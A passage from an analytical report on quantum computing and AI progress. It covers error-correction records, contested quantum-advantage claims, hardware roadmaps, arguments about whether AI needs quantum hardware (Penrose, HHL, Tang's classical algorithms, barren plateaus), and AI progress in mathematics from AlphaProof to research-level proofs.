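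In a separate test at distance 5, Clifford operations on two logical qubits had about 70 errors per million. Ordinary computers can simulate this limited set of operations efficiently, even on many qubits. Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech called the work impressive but said it remained to be seen whether error rates would stay this low in more complex operations, according to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026).

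A quantum computer that can run any algorithm needs at least one operation outside the Clifford set, usually the T gate. Error-correcting codes often don't provide this gate directly, so the machine has to keep preparing and consuming "magic states" as it runs. In October Google reported about 40 times fewer errors in preparing these states on Willow, using a method that discards 92% of attempts. Exame's *Google reduz erros em etapa-chave da computação quântica* (2026) puts their fidelity, or closeness to the intended state, at about 99.99%.

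Companies also compete on how many logical qubits they have, but these numbers are hard to compare. In late 2024, Microsoft and Atom Computing entangled 24, linking them in one joint quantum state (Live Science, *New quantum computing milestone smashes entanglement world record*). In September 2026, Infleqtion, another company that uses single atoms as qubits, did the same with 30 logical qubits made from 80 physical ones, fewer than three physical qubits for each logical one. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) tests Quantinuum's own Helix code, which fits two logical qubits into 20 physical ones but had about ten times as many errors as the later record.

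### Quantum advantage and its challengers

A quantum computer has an advantage when it does a calculation that no ordinary computer can do in a reasonable time. The calculation need not be useful. Most of the well-known claims of advantage involve sampling, which means running a complicated circuit, measuring the qubits and collecting the strings of bits. As circuits get harder to simulate, it gets harder to check that the quantum computer ran them correctly.

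| Claim | Task | Quantum time against classical estimate | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2019 | Sampling from a random 53-qubit circuit | 200 seconds against 10,000 years | Classical methods give better samples in less time |
| Google, December 2024 | Sampling from a larger random circuit | 5 minutes against 10 septillion years | No efficient way to check the samples |
| Google, October 2025 | Estimating a quantity that depends on interference among many qubits | 13,000 times faster than a supercomputer | Another quantum computer can check the answer |
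| IBM, July 2026 | Sampling from a circuit of 70 encoded qubits with 468 T gates | 15 minutes against an infeasible time | Others simulated it in about 159 GPU-hours |
| IBM, revised version | The same kind of circuit, with 64 qubits and 314 T gates | 14.5 minutes against an infeasible time | Classical samplers match the speed with better quality |

IBM's experiment was meant to solve the checking problem. In *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) start with a Clifford circuit, whose fidelity they can measure. Extra qubits check for errors during each run, and the team discards every run in which a check detects one. This method detects errors rather than correcting them, and it keeps only about 4 runs in 10,000. The team then adds T gates, which make the circuit hard to simulate, but only in places where the checks can't detect them.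 The measured fidelity therefore carries over to the hard circuit, with a small deduction. They certified a fidelity of at least 0.349, where 1 is perfect.

In IBM's July announcement, research director Jay Gambetta said, "We are now firmly in the quantum advantage era" (IBM, 2026). Other researchers soon simulated that first circuit by exploiting the open ends of its line of qubits. IBM and its partners joined the ends into a ring.

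In November, Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) matched the ring version using eight graphics processors (*Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*). They took 864 seconds to produce as many samples as IBM's machine had in 870 seconds, and certified a fidelity of at least 0.908. They also reproduced, in 21 minutes, an earlier 70-qubit IBM experiment that used no T gates. Estimates of how long a classical computer would need for that experiment had run as high as $10^{25}$ seconds, over 20 million times the age of the universe.

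The checks had made the ring version easier to simulate because they left almost no room for T gates early in the circuit. The last ten of its 73 layers held 278 of the 314 T gates. A T gate so near the end has little chance to affect other qubits, so a simulation can include it with little extra computation. IBM's team responded with a circuit that has 35 T gates in its first half, which the methods of Qiu and colleagues cannot simulate. The new circuit's certified fidelity is only 0.162.

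An estimate of classical running time covers only the methods people have tried, so a new claim of advantage should be treated as provisional until specialists have had a good chance to challenge it. But classical methods do have limits. The one that reproduced the experiment without T gates needs 256 gibibytes of memory for 70 qubits and about a thousand times as much for 90.

Simulations of materials are closer to being useful. Google and Quantinuum machines have simulated how electrons move and interact on a six-by-six grid, a problem too large for exact classical calculation. The results differed from those of approximate classical methods, and the company Phasecraft argues that the quantum results are more trustworthy. Preskill still thinks present machines have limited commercial value. Google's 2025 method could eventually help work out the structure of molecules, but the company's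 scientists estimated this would take a machine 10,000 times larger, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Unveils Quantum Computing Breakthrough With Willow Chip*.

### Roadmaps to 2030

In November 2025 IBM (2025) promised quantum advantage by the end of 2026 and a fault-tolerant computer, one that computes correctly despite errors in its parts, by 2029. Tom's Hardware's *IBM unveils new 'Quantum Nighthawk' 120-qubit processor and software stack* gives the intermediate targets. The main public targets now stand as follows:

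| Target | Date | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM: 7,500 operations on 120 physical qubits | 2026 | Met |
| IBM: quantum advantage | End of 2026 | Claimed in July, then challenged |
| IBM: Kookaburra, a module that both stores and processes logical qubits | 2026 | Absent from IBM's main November announcement |
| IBM: 10,000 operations, and 1,040 physical qubits in two linked chips | 2027 | Planned |
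| US Department of Energy: 100 logical qubits and 100,000 hard operations | Late 2028 | IBM has reached 70 logical qubits and under 500 such operations |
| IBM: Starling, with 200 logical qubits and 100 million operations | 2029 | Planned |
| Quantinuum: Apollo, a universal fault-tolerant computer | 2029 | Planned |

IBM clearly met one target, which concerns physical qubits. IBM (2026) reported on 11 November that its Nighthawk r2 chip could run more than 7,500 operations accurately. Kookaburra matters more for fault tolerance, because storing a logical qubit is of little use unless the machine can also compute with it. Xataka's *IBM prepara Kookaburra, el procesador cuántico* had described IBM as very likely to present Kookaburra in November.

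The step to Starling is very large. Even at Quantinuum's record rate of five errors per million, Starling's 100 million operations would produce about 500 errors. The Energy Department's target is nearer, but The Vanguard USA's *IBM, ORNL and AMD launch quantum error-correction platform* (2026) reports that IBM would still have to increase the number of hard operations about 230-fold to reach it. IBM's experiments so far have also relied on discarding nearly every run, and larger programs would need more runs for each usable result.

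Quantinuum projects that about 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical qubits with an error rate of one in a trillion, which allows about 300 physical qubits for each logical one. With $\Lambda = 12$, the formula above gives a distance of about 19 to 21. Each logical qubit would then need roughly 270 to 330 physical qubits to hold the information and about as many again to check it. So the projection seems to require either reusing a smaller pool of checking qubits or further improvements in the hardware. It would also require about 300 times as many physical qubits as Helios has.

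The estimated hardware requirements are falling too. Preskill notes that Craig Gidney of Google used better algorithms and error-correcting codes to cut the estimated number of physical qubits needed to break a widely used form of encryption from 20 million to less than 1 million. The estimate assumes ordinary error rates of about one in a thousand. Timetables for useful quantum computing therefore depend on theory as well as engineering.

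### AI tools for building quantum computers

AI already helps with decoding. Google DeepMind's AlphaQubit is a neural network that learns to infer errors from the pattern of check measurements. Google's 2024 experiment used a decoder of this type, trained partly on data from the chip. With this decoder, there were 1.43 logical errors per thousand cycles at distance 7, compared with 1.71 for the best conventional decoder on the same chip, and $\Lambda$ was 2.14 instead of 2.04. With the conventional decoder's figures, the worked example above would need distance 29 and 1,681 physical qubits per logical qubit, so the neural network would save 224 physical qubits for every logical one.

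But the neural network decoder was too slow to use during a calculation. It needed 24 microseconds for each cycle, while Willow produces a new set of measurements every 1.1 microseconds. At distance 5, the faster conventional decoder that Google ran in real time had a logical error rate of 0.35%, compared with 0.27% for the neural network when run afterwards.

On Helios, by contrast, Quantinuum's main conventional decoder outperformed two neural networks at distance 5, failing in 17 of 21,600 runs against their 37 and 29. The networks had been trained only on simulated data. They were fast enough for real-time use, but so was another conventional decoder, Frontier, which failed in 18 runs. Neither experiment showed AI decoding beating the best alternative within the time available, which it must do to be useful.

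AI can also help with design. Infleqtion credits an AI-assisted discovery with halving the number of physical gates in a key logical operation, according to Asianet Newsable's *INFQ Stock Surges After Infleqtion Solves Key Technical Hurdle* (2026). Using fewer gates helps because each one can introduce an error. But much of the work in building a quantum computer is manufacturing. IBM says it at least halved the time needed to develop a new processor, and Hardwareluxx's *IBM Quantum Nighthawk r3* attributes this to moving production to a plant that uses larger silicon wafers.

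## Whether AI needs quantum computers or would learn faster on them

Some people who link quantum computing to general AI think that intelligence depends on quantum physics and that ordinary chips could therefore never produce it. Others accept that ordinary chips are enough in principle but expect AI to learn much faster on quantum machines.

The quantum industry often blurs the two. Baker (2023), in *Power With, Not Power Over*, reports a talk by a Fujitsu director on how quantum computing could contribute to AGI. Koetsier (2026), in *Quantum computing + AI + agents = AGI?*, interviews Mykola Maksymenko, co-founder of the quantum software company Haiqu, who had recently told his team that he thought AGI was here. But his main examples are of AI helping quantum research. He used AI agents to reproduce, in a couple of days, a version of a three-year project to load a genome onto a quantum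 computer. This is evidence about agents, but it doesn't suggest that a quantum computer made the AI more capable.

### Penrose's argument from mathematics

The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose argues that human understanding involves something no computation can reproduce. He starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931, and the argument goes roughly like this:

1. For any consistent set of formal rules that can handle arithmetic, there is a statement G that is true exactly when the rules can't prove it.
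2. If the rules proved G, then G would be false, and consistent rules can't prove a false statement of this kind. So the rules can't prove G, which makes G true.
3. A mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true.
4. The mathematician therefore isn't just following those rules. The same goes for any other set of rules, including any computer program.

The third step is the weak point because it assumes that the rules are consistent. If a brain ran an enormous program, its owner wouldn't know what the program was, let alone whether it was consistent. People also make mistakes in mathematics, so the program may well be inconsistent. The mathematician has proved only that if the rules are consistent, then G is true, and a computer can prove that too.

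Even if Penrose were right, quantum computers of the kind IBM and Quantinuum are building wouldn't help. An ordinary computer can simulate $n$ qubits by tracking all $2^n$ amplitudes. This becomes hopelessly slow as $n$ grows, but given enough time and memory it gives the same answers. So although quantum computers can solve some problems faster, they can't compute anything that ordinary ones can't compute in principle. In *Quantum Is Not the Answer to AI*, the physicist Orzel (2025) similarly argues that anything with two states, even a bag of pennies, can do any computation if it has rules for flipping between them.

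So Penrose needs physics beyond ordinary quantum mechanics. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff look for it in microtubules, hollow protein cylinders that help cells keep their shape. They propose that these proteins enter superpositions of different shapes, and that gravity makes the superpositions collapse in a way no computer could reproduce. If they are right, building a mind would require a machine that exploits this collapse, and nobody plans to build one.

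### Whether superpositions could last in the brain

The Penrose-Hameroff proposal also needs the superpositions to last long enough to affect thought. This is difficult in a warm, wet brain, because any particle that bounces off a superposed object carries away information about the object's position, which destroys the superposition (a process called decoherence).

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how quickly decoherence would destroy a superposition in the brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross a membrane roughly 10 nanometres thick. A neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing would have all of those ions on both sides at once, and a single collision between one of them and a water molecule would destroy the superposition. Tegmark estimated that this takes about $10^{-20}$ seconds for neurons and $10^{-13}$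 seconds for microtubules. The brain processes that matter for thinking take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times longer than either estimate.

In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński agree with Tegmark that neurons don't exist in a superposition of firing and not firing, but argue that he analysed a microtubule model nobody had proposed. He assumed that the superposed positions were 24 nanometres apart, the width of a microtubule, whereas Penrose and Hameroff's model needs a separation only about the size of an atomic nucleus, roughly seven orders of magnitude smaller. Hagan and colleagues also object that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, the opposite of what physicists observe. After correcting for the differences between the models, they calculate that superpositions last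 $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ seconds.

The corrected decoherence time is much longer, but still far too short. In one of Hagan and colleagues' own examples, a billion superposed proteins, spread over about a thousand neurons, would take half a second to collapse under gravity. Ordinary decoherence would happen at least 5,000 times sooner. They suggest that ordered water and a gel of another protein shield the microtubules, which would stretch the decoherence time to between a hundredth and a tenth of a second and close most of the gap. This suggestion is much more speculative than their corrections to Tegmark's model.

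Other critics fall in between. Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, conclude that the Penrose-Hameroff model is incompatible with decoherence but that Tegmark's specific cases don't rule out every quantum account of the brain. *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), a reply to Tegmark that reuses his title, defends a theory of mind in which decoherence plays a useful role. According to the paper, this theory doesn't rely on the quantum effects that quantum computers use, so it gives no reason to think AI needs a quantum computer.

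Tegmark has a more general argument that seems hard to refute. If conscious experiences correspond to patterns of firing neurons, any well-shielded quantum process could affect those experiences only by interacting with the neurons, which would destroy its superposition.

A general AI has to match what people can do, but it needn't work the way their brains do. Penrose chose mathematical understanding as his central example, and mathematics is where AI on ordinary chips has surprised forecasters most. This doesn't refute him, since a program might solve a problem without what he would call understanding. But if ordinary chips faced a barrier in mathematics, we would expect to have seen some sign of it by now, and we haven't.

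### The HHL algorithm

The claim that quantum computers would speed up learning is more plausible. Machine learning consists largely of linear algebra, and so does quantum mechanics. Much of the excitement about combining them goes back to Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd (2008), in *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations*. Their algorithm, known as HHL after its inventors, deals with equations of the form

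$$A\vec{x} = \vec{b},$$

where $A$ is a known table of numbers, $\vec{b}$ is a known list and $\vec{x}$ is the list to find. Simple kinds of learning come down to such equations. To predict house prices from size, age and location, for example, one solves for the weight that each of these should have.

HHL works in four stages:

1. The computer stores $\vec{b}$ in the amplitudes of a set of qubits. Thirty qubits have about a billion amplitudes, so they can hold a billion numbers.
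2. It splits $\vec{b}$ into components that $A$ merely stretches or shrinks, and finds the stretching factor for each one.
3. It divides each component by its factor, which undoes the effect of $A$. If the components are 0.6 and 0.8 and the factors are 1 and 0.5, the results are 0.6 and 1.6. This stage works only some of the time, so the computer has to repeat it.
4. The qubits now hold a state whose amplitudes are proportional to the entries of $\vec{x}$.

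With later improvements, the number of steps grows roughly as $\log(n)\,\kappa s/\epsilon$. Here $n$ is the number of unknowns, $s$ is the number of non-zero entries in each row of $A$, $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest stretching factor to the smallest, and $\epsilon$ is the error allowed. For a trillion unknowns, with $s = 10$, $\kappa = 100$ and an error of 1%, that is about 4 million steps. An ordinary computer would need about $5 \times 10^{14}$ steps, by the formula Harrow and colleagues give for a good classical method. Both figures leave out constant factors, but the second is about 100 million times the first.

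The catch is in the first and last stages. The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*, a 2015 essay, set out four conditions for the speed-up to be real:

1. The computer must be able to load $\vec{b}$ quickly. Reading a trillion numbers from a list takes a trillion steps, which already wipes out the advantage.
2. It must be able to apply $A$ efficiently, which usually means that most entries of $A$ are zero and that the machine can look up the others quickly.
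3. $\kappa$ must stay small. If it grows in proportion to $n$, so does the running time.
4. The user must want only a summary of $\vec{x}$. Measuring the final state gives limited statistical information, and learning one particular entry generally means running the algorithm about $n$ times.

Some summaries are useful. *New Developments in Quantum Algorithms* (2010) gives the example of a solution whose entries are all 1 or −1, where measurement can estimate what fraction are −1. But a language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, and someone who trains one needs all of them.

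Loading data would be a problem even for a very good quantum computer. In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) compare a hypothetical future quantum computer with 10,000 logical qubits to one ordinary graphics chip. They estimate that the quantum computer could take in about 1 gigabit per second and the chip 10,000. At those rates, the quantum computer would need 3.7 days to read 40 terabytes of text (very roughly ten trillion word fragments) once, and the chip would need 32 seconds. A few days is tolerable for a single pass, but measurement destroys the quantum state, so an algorithm that runs many times may have to reload the data for each run.

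HHL does give a speed-up for some equations. Harrow and colleagues proved that linear equations can encode any quantum computation, so a classical method that could quickly do everything HHL can do could also quickly factor large numbers. Aaronson replies that equations built this way are extremely artificial, and that the speed-up comes from the quantum algorithm they encode. He knew of one attempt to work out a practical use from start to finish, for calculating how radio waves scatter off smooth objects. It appeared to meet his conditions, but its inventors couldn't rule out an equally fast classical method for such a restricted problem.

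### Tang's classical algorithms

For a while, the best candidate for a practical speed-up was a quantum algorithm for recommending products, published by Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash in 2016. Unlike most competing algorithms, it included a complete method for loading the data. If customers fall into a small number of types, it could produce good recommendations in a time that grew only with the logarithm of the number of customers and products. This was exponentially faster than any classical algorithm then known.

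Ewin Tang tried to prove that no classical algorithm could match Kerenidis and Prakash's quantum algorithm for recommendation systems, but her failed attempt led her to one that could, published in *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (Tang, 2018). She noticed that the data structure Kerenidis and Prakash used to prepare quantum states also lets an ordinary computer pick entries of a list at random with probability proportional to their squares, which is what measuring a quantum state does.

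This kind of sampling is surprisingly powerful. Suppose we want to compare the lists $u = (3, 4)$ and $v = (4, 3)$ by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, which gives 24. We can instead pick the first position with probability 9/25 or the second with probability 16/25, and then calculate $25\,v_i/u_i$ for the position $i$ we picked. The two possible results are 33.3 and 18.75, and on average they give

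$$\tfrac{9}{25} \times 33.3 + \tfrac{16}{25} \times 18.75 = 24.$$

For two entries this is pointless. For a trillion, a modest number of samples can give a good estimate without reading the whole list.

Researchers soon found similar classical algorithms for other tasks on which quantum computers had seemed exponentially faster, including some methods of classifying data and finding its main patterns. Tang's guideline is that if a comparison assumes a quantum computer can load data quickly, it should also assume the classical computer can sample that data quickly.

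Her result doesn't rule out an advantage for quantum computers. The running time she proved grows with the twelfth power of the number of customer types, so ten types multiply it by a trillion. She suspected the true exponents were much smaller, but a quantum computer could still be faster in practice, even without an exponential advantage. Her method also depends on the data having a few dominant patterns. HHL can handle tables of numbers that don't, and on his blog Aaronson still includes the kind of problem it solves among the main classes known to allow very large quantum speed-ups.

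### Barren plateaus

Another approach treats a quantum circuit as a kind of neural network. The circuit's operations have adjustable angles, which an ordinary computer changes a little at a time to improve the circuit's score on a task. This approach avoids many of HHL's requirements and suits today's small quantum computers.

In many of these circuits, however, adjusting the angles hardly changes the score. Researchers call this a barren plateau, and it usually gets exponentially worse as the circuit grows. In a typical case the slope shrinks as $2^{-n/2}$ for $n$ qubits, and because each measurement gives a random result, detecting the slope takes about $2^n$ runs. For 50 qubits that is about $10^{15}$ runs, which at a thousand runs per second would take about 36,000 years, just to find out which way to turn one angle. *Barren Plateaus Beyond Observable Concentration* (2026) lists entanglement,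 hardware noise and the choice of score among the causes.

Designers can avoid barren plateaus by giving the circuit more structure, but that structure often makes the circuit easier to simulate on an ordinary computer. In *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?*, Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023) examined commonly used designs and found that many of those without barren plateaus effectively use only a small part of the space of quantum states. An ordinary computer can simulate that part, although it may first need some data from a quantum device.

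This trade-off has not been proved for every circuit. *Structure makes quantum circuits trainable* (November 2026) gives a condition that guarantees trainability and notes that a circuit can meet it without being easy to simulate, but the paper does not claim a quantum advantage. *Quantum Machine Learning for Industrial Applications* (2026) accepts the trade-off and aims for a smaller advantage that grows only polynomially with problem size. AI does not yet offer a way around the trade-off. According to *Beyond QAOA* (2026), AI can choose better starting angles and save some runs, but this doesn't remove the plateaus.

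### Where quantum learning does have an advantage

Researchers have proved that quantum computers have large advantages on some specially built problems. Aaronson describes one in which a computer has to compare one list with the Fourier transform of another (the second list rewritten as a sum of waves). Each entry of the transform depends on every entry of the original, so the sampling trick above doesn't work. A quantum computer needs about $\log n$ steps, and any classical computer needs at least about $\sqrt{n}/\log n$. The quantum computer still has to prepare both lists quickly as quantum states, and ordinary learning tasks rarely take this form.

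Quantum computers also have an advantage when the data are themselves quantum. Suppose a physicist can produce many copies of an unknown quantum state and wants to learn about it. An ordinary computer can work only with the results of measuring the copies, but a quantum computer can store two copies and measure them together, which for some questions requires exponentially fewer copies. Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues showed this on a Google machine in 2022, and *Eliminating Vendor Lock-In in Quantum Machine Learning via Framework-Agnostic Neural Networks* (2026) cites their work as an experimental demonstration of quantum advantage. This advantage could be very useful in physics laboratories, but general-purpose models learn from text, images and software, which are classical data.

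The most important recent claim does concern classical data. In *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) proved that a small quantum computer can perform some standard learning tasks that would require exponentially more memory on a classical machine. Several of the researchers work at Google, and two, Ryan Babbush and Jarrod McClean, had earlier published one of the best-known warnings about overrated quantum speed-ups.

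Their method deals with the loading problem by never storing the data. Suppose there are 1,000 items, each with a label of 0 or 1, and the computer receives 100,000 randomly chosen examples. Each time it receives an item labelled 1, it rotates that item's amplitude by a hundredth of a half-turn and then discards the example. Each item turns up about 100 times, so the amplitudes of items labelled 1 rotate by about half a turn in total, which reverses their signs. The other amplitudes don't change. The qubits now carry information about the whole data set that a quantum algorithm can use. More examples make the rotations more accurate.

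Zhao and colleagues used simulations to estimate the benefit on two real data sets, one of film reviews and one of gene activity in blood cells. With fewer than 60 logical qubits, the quantum method needed 10,000 to a million times less memory than the classical methods they compared it with. Unusually for this field, their proof doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about which problems are hard for ordinary computers.

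The advantage is in memory, though, not speed. Zhao and colleagues say that a classical computer with enough memory to hold the data has a comparable running time and may be faster in practice, because each operation takes less time. Film reviews fit easily on a laptop, so the method looks much more useful for something like a particle collider, which produces more data than anyone can keep. Zhao and colleagues also compared the method only with general-purpose classical methods, and left comparisons with methods tailored to each data set for later work.

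Their theorems cover linear equations, a simple kind of classification and a way of summarising data, but not training a large neural network. Their compact result relies on the answer having a simple structure. A language model has to retain an enormous number of separate facts, and $n$ qubits can't return more than $n$ bits of arbitrary information. So I/O limits like those Hoefler and colleagues describe would probably still apply to a language model.

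### When a quadratic speed-up pays off

Many proposals for quantum learning would give only a quadratic speed-up, in which a job that takes an ordinary computer $M^2$ steps takes a quantum computer $M$. The best-known example is Grover's algorithm, which can find one marked item among a million in about a thousand steps. But each quantum step is much slower than an ordinary one, which reduces the gain. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), a report on a US workshop, says quantum operations are unlikely ever to be faster than ordinary ones.

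If a quantum step takes $q$ seconds and a classical step takes $c$, the quantum computer finishes first when

$$Mq < M^2c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M > \frac{q}{c}.$$

If a quantum computer takes $M$ steps of $q$ seconds each on a problem that takes a classical computer $M^2$ steps of $c$ seconds each, the quantum computer is faster only when its running time, $Mq$, is longer than $q^2/c$. With a quantum step of a millisecond and a classical step of a nanosecond, this break-even time is $10^{-6}/10^{-9} = 1{,}000$ seconds, or about 17 minutes.

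But AI developers don't use one processor. The jobs that allow quadratic speed-ups are usually easy to divide up, and a million processors working together multiply the break-even time by a million, to about 32 years. Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, give a general formula that also covers larger speed-ups. With the same step times, it gives:

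| Classical steps for $M$ quantum steps | Break-even against one processor | Break-even against a million processors |
|---|---|---|
| $M^2$ (quadratic) | 17 minutes | 32 years |
| $M^3$ (cubic) | 1 second | 17 minutes |
| $M^4$ (quartic) | 0.1 seconds | 10 seconds |

Because $q$ is squared in the quadratic case, quantum hardware a hundred times faster would cut the break-even time from 32 years to about 28 hours. But a millisecond per quantum step is already optimistic. Babbush and colleagues estimated that one basic logical gate would take about 170 microseconds on a superconducting machine, so only about six would fit in a millisecond. In their most realistic example, a method for solving optimisation problems, each quantum step took 440 milliseconds and the break-even time was 320 days against a single processor. *Quantum algorithm for credit valuation adjustments* (2021) found somewhat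 better prospects for a financial calculation by using a cleverer circuit design, but still projected an advantage only on very large problems.

Breaking even is much harder with neural networks, because a single step may involve running the whole network. Hoefler and colleagues calculated how much arithmetic each step can contain if a quantum computer is to break even with one ordinary chip within about two weeks. The limit is less than one multiplication for a quadratic speed-up and about 2.8 million for a quartic one. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers does about 200 billion arithmetic operations for each word fragment it produces, so breaking even would take over 2,000 years even with a quartic speed-up. Only an exponential or near-exponential speed-up would make quantum computers useful for this kind of work.

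### Chemistry data and other indirect benefits

Quantum computers may help AI more by generating data for it than by running it. Hoefler and colleagues consider chemistry and materials science the most promising applications. In these fields, a short description of a molecule can lead to a very hard calculation with a short answer, so the loading problem hardly matters. There is also good theoretical evidence that quantum computers have an advantage in some of these calculations. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) describes a proof that a quantum computer can efficiently simulate how a quantum system cools into a locally stable state, which a classical computer can't do efficiently unless the two kinds of computer are equally powerful.

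A developer could use a quantum computer to calculate the properties of some molecules accurately, then train an ordinary neural network on the results to predict the properties of others. The trained network would run without the quantum computer. This would be most valuable for molecules on which the usual approximations fail.

The data would be slow to produce at first. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that useful chemistry will need between $10^9$ and $10^{12}$ operations. If each takes 10 microseconds and they run one after another, a calculation lasts between about three hours and four months. Even if every calculation took only three hours, one machine would need about four months to produce a thousand examples. Such a small data set might be enough to correct a network trained on millions of less accurate calculations, but probably not to train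 one from scratch.

The result would be a better specialised system for chemistry, which might eventually lead to better materials for computer chips and so to cheaper training for every kind of AI. Those gains would take years of laboratory work and manufacturing after the calculation, and they wouldn't by themselves enable a model to retain last week's instructions or detect that a project is going wrong.

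### Timing

The hardware would also have to be ready in time. IBM's Starling, due in 2029, should run 100 million operations on 200 logical qubits. That is a tenth of the minimum for chemistry in *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation*. Starling would have more than enough qubits for the method of Zhao and colleagues, but each example uses some of the available operations. If each used 1,000, Starling could process at most 100,000 examples. Hoefler and colleagues' machine would have 10,000 logical qubits, 50 times as many as Starling, and they expected it only in the coming decades.

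Kokotajlo, Legg and Hassabis, by contrast, expect something like AGI, or the automation of AI research, by around the time Starling is due. If they are right, general AI will arrive without significant help from quantum computers. If Erdil's 2040 or the Forecasting Research Institute panel's 2050 is closer to the truth, there will be time for quantum chemistry to improve some specialised systems and perhaps some chips. Progress or delays in quantum computing therefore give little reason to change forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

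A hardware milestone alone, such as Starling arriving on schedule, shouldn't change this assessment much, but a new algorithm could. It would have to train a large neural network on ordinary data exponentially faster, including the time to load the data and read out the finished model. Researchers like Tang would also have to spend a few years trying to match it on an ordinary computer without success.

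## Whether specialised systems lead to general ones

Quantum computers may eventually help researchers build better specialised systems for chemistry, but it isn't obvious that better specialised systems bring general AI closer. The evidence varies by field. In mathematics, general-purpose models overtook specialised systems within about a year. In protein structure, weather forecasting and chess, specialised systems took a large lead and have probably kept it.

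### What AlphaGo passed on

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. One neural network suggested promising moves, another estimated who was winning, and the program used both to search through possible lines of play. It learned first from records of human games and then by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaZero, used one algorithm to learn chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go without records of human games.

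DeepMind used the same method for each game but still had to train a separate network for each one. In Sutton's other examples of the bitter lesson, too, researchers could reuse the method on a new task but not the skill a system had already learned.

The method needs an automatic way to tell success from failure. Games provide one because the rules determine who won. Mathematics does too, if someone writes the proof in a form a computer can check.

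### From AlphaProof to Gemini

In July 2024 DeepMind tried two specialised systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students with six very hard problems worth seven points each. One of them, AlphaProof, applies AlphaZero's algorithm to proofs written in Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how it learned:

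1. A version of Google's Gemini language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean.
2. AlphaProof searched for steps that would prove or disprove each statement.
3. Lean checked the steps. Each valid proof then became training material, which prepared the model for harder problems.

Bad translations probably did little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. AlphaProof continued training during the competition, practising on variations of the problem it was trying to solve.

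The other system, AlphaGeometry 2, does only geometry. Its language model proposes extra points and lines to draw, and a conventional program works out what follows from them. It solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Together the two systems solved four problems, including one that only five of the 609 contestants solved. They failed on both problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

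A year later DeepMind used Gemini Deep Think, a version of its general-purpose model that explores several solutions at once. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the model solved five of the six problems, and the Olympiad's president confirmed the score. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind makes AI history with gold medal win* reports that the model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

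| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the problems | People translated them into formal language | Official text |
| Time | Minutes for one problem, up to three days for others | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Score out of 42 | 28 | 35 |
| Gold-medal threshold | 29 | 35 |

The scores come from different exams, so the seven-point gap is only a rough measure of improvement. To prepare Gemini, DeepMind also gave it a collection of worked solutions and general advice on Olympiad problems. But Gemini no longer needed people to translate the problems or days to solve them, which is a much clearer improvement.

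Hubert, Mehta and colleagues published the full method behind AlphaProof in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* in November 2025, four months after Gemini had passed AlphaProof's score. They acknowledged that AlphaProof had limitations on other kinds of difficult problem, according to Nature Asia (2025).

### From competition problems to research

FrontierMath Tier 4 is much harder than the Olympiad. It consists of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, each with a definite answer that a program can check. A model gets credit for the right answer even if it can't prove it.

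When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. It then solved the only remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated.

The correction makes the two scores harder to compare, because it addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, but it can't explain much of the rise. Even if the errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, a model that scored 5% overall would have solved only $5/0.58 \approx 9\%$ of the sound ones, far below 97.6%.

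OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a newer internal model proved that a fluid that starts at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. A group of about 10,000 copies of the model found the proof 88 hours after the first copies started. OpenAI's staff helped steer the work by giving different versions of the problem to different groups, moving more copies to Navier–Stokes after the system solved a related problem, and using another AI tool to pass the best ideas between groups. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates the computing cost at $6 million to $10 million.

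Lean has accepted the proof, and the mathematicians NPR spoke to believed it was correct, although they found the 166-page written version nearly unreadable. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the $1 million prize. The official problem allows the outside force, but Scientific American calls this an often-ignored part of the problem. In November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic claimed a proof without any outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that they hadn't yet released a numerical certificate that their proof depends on.

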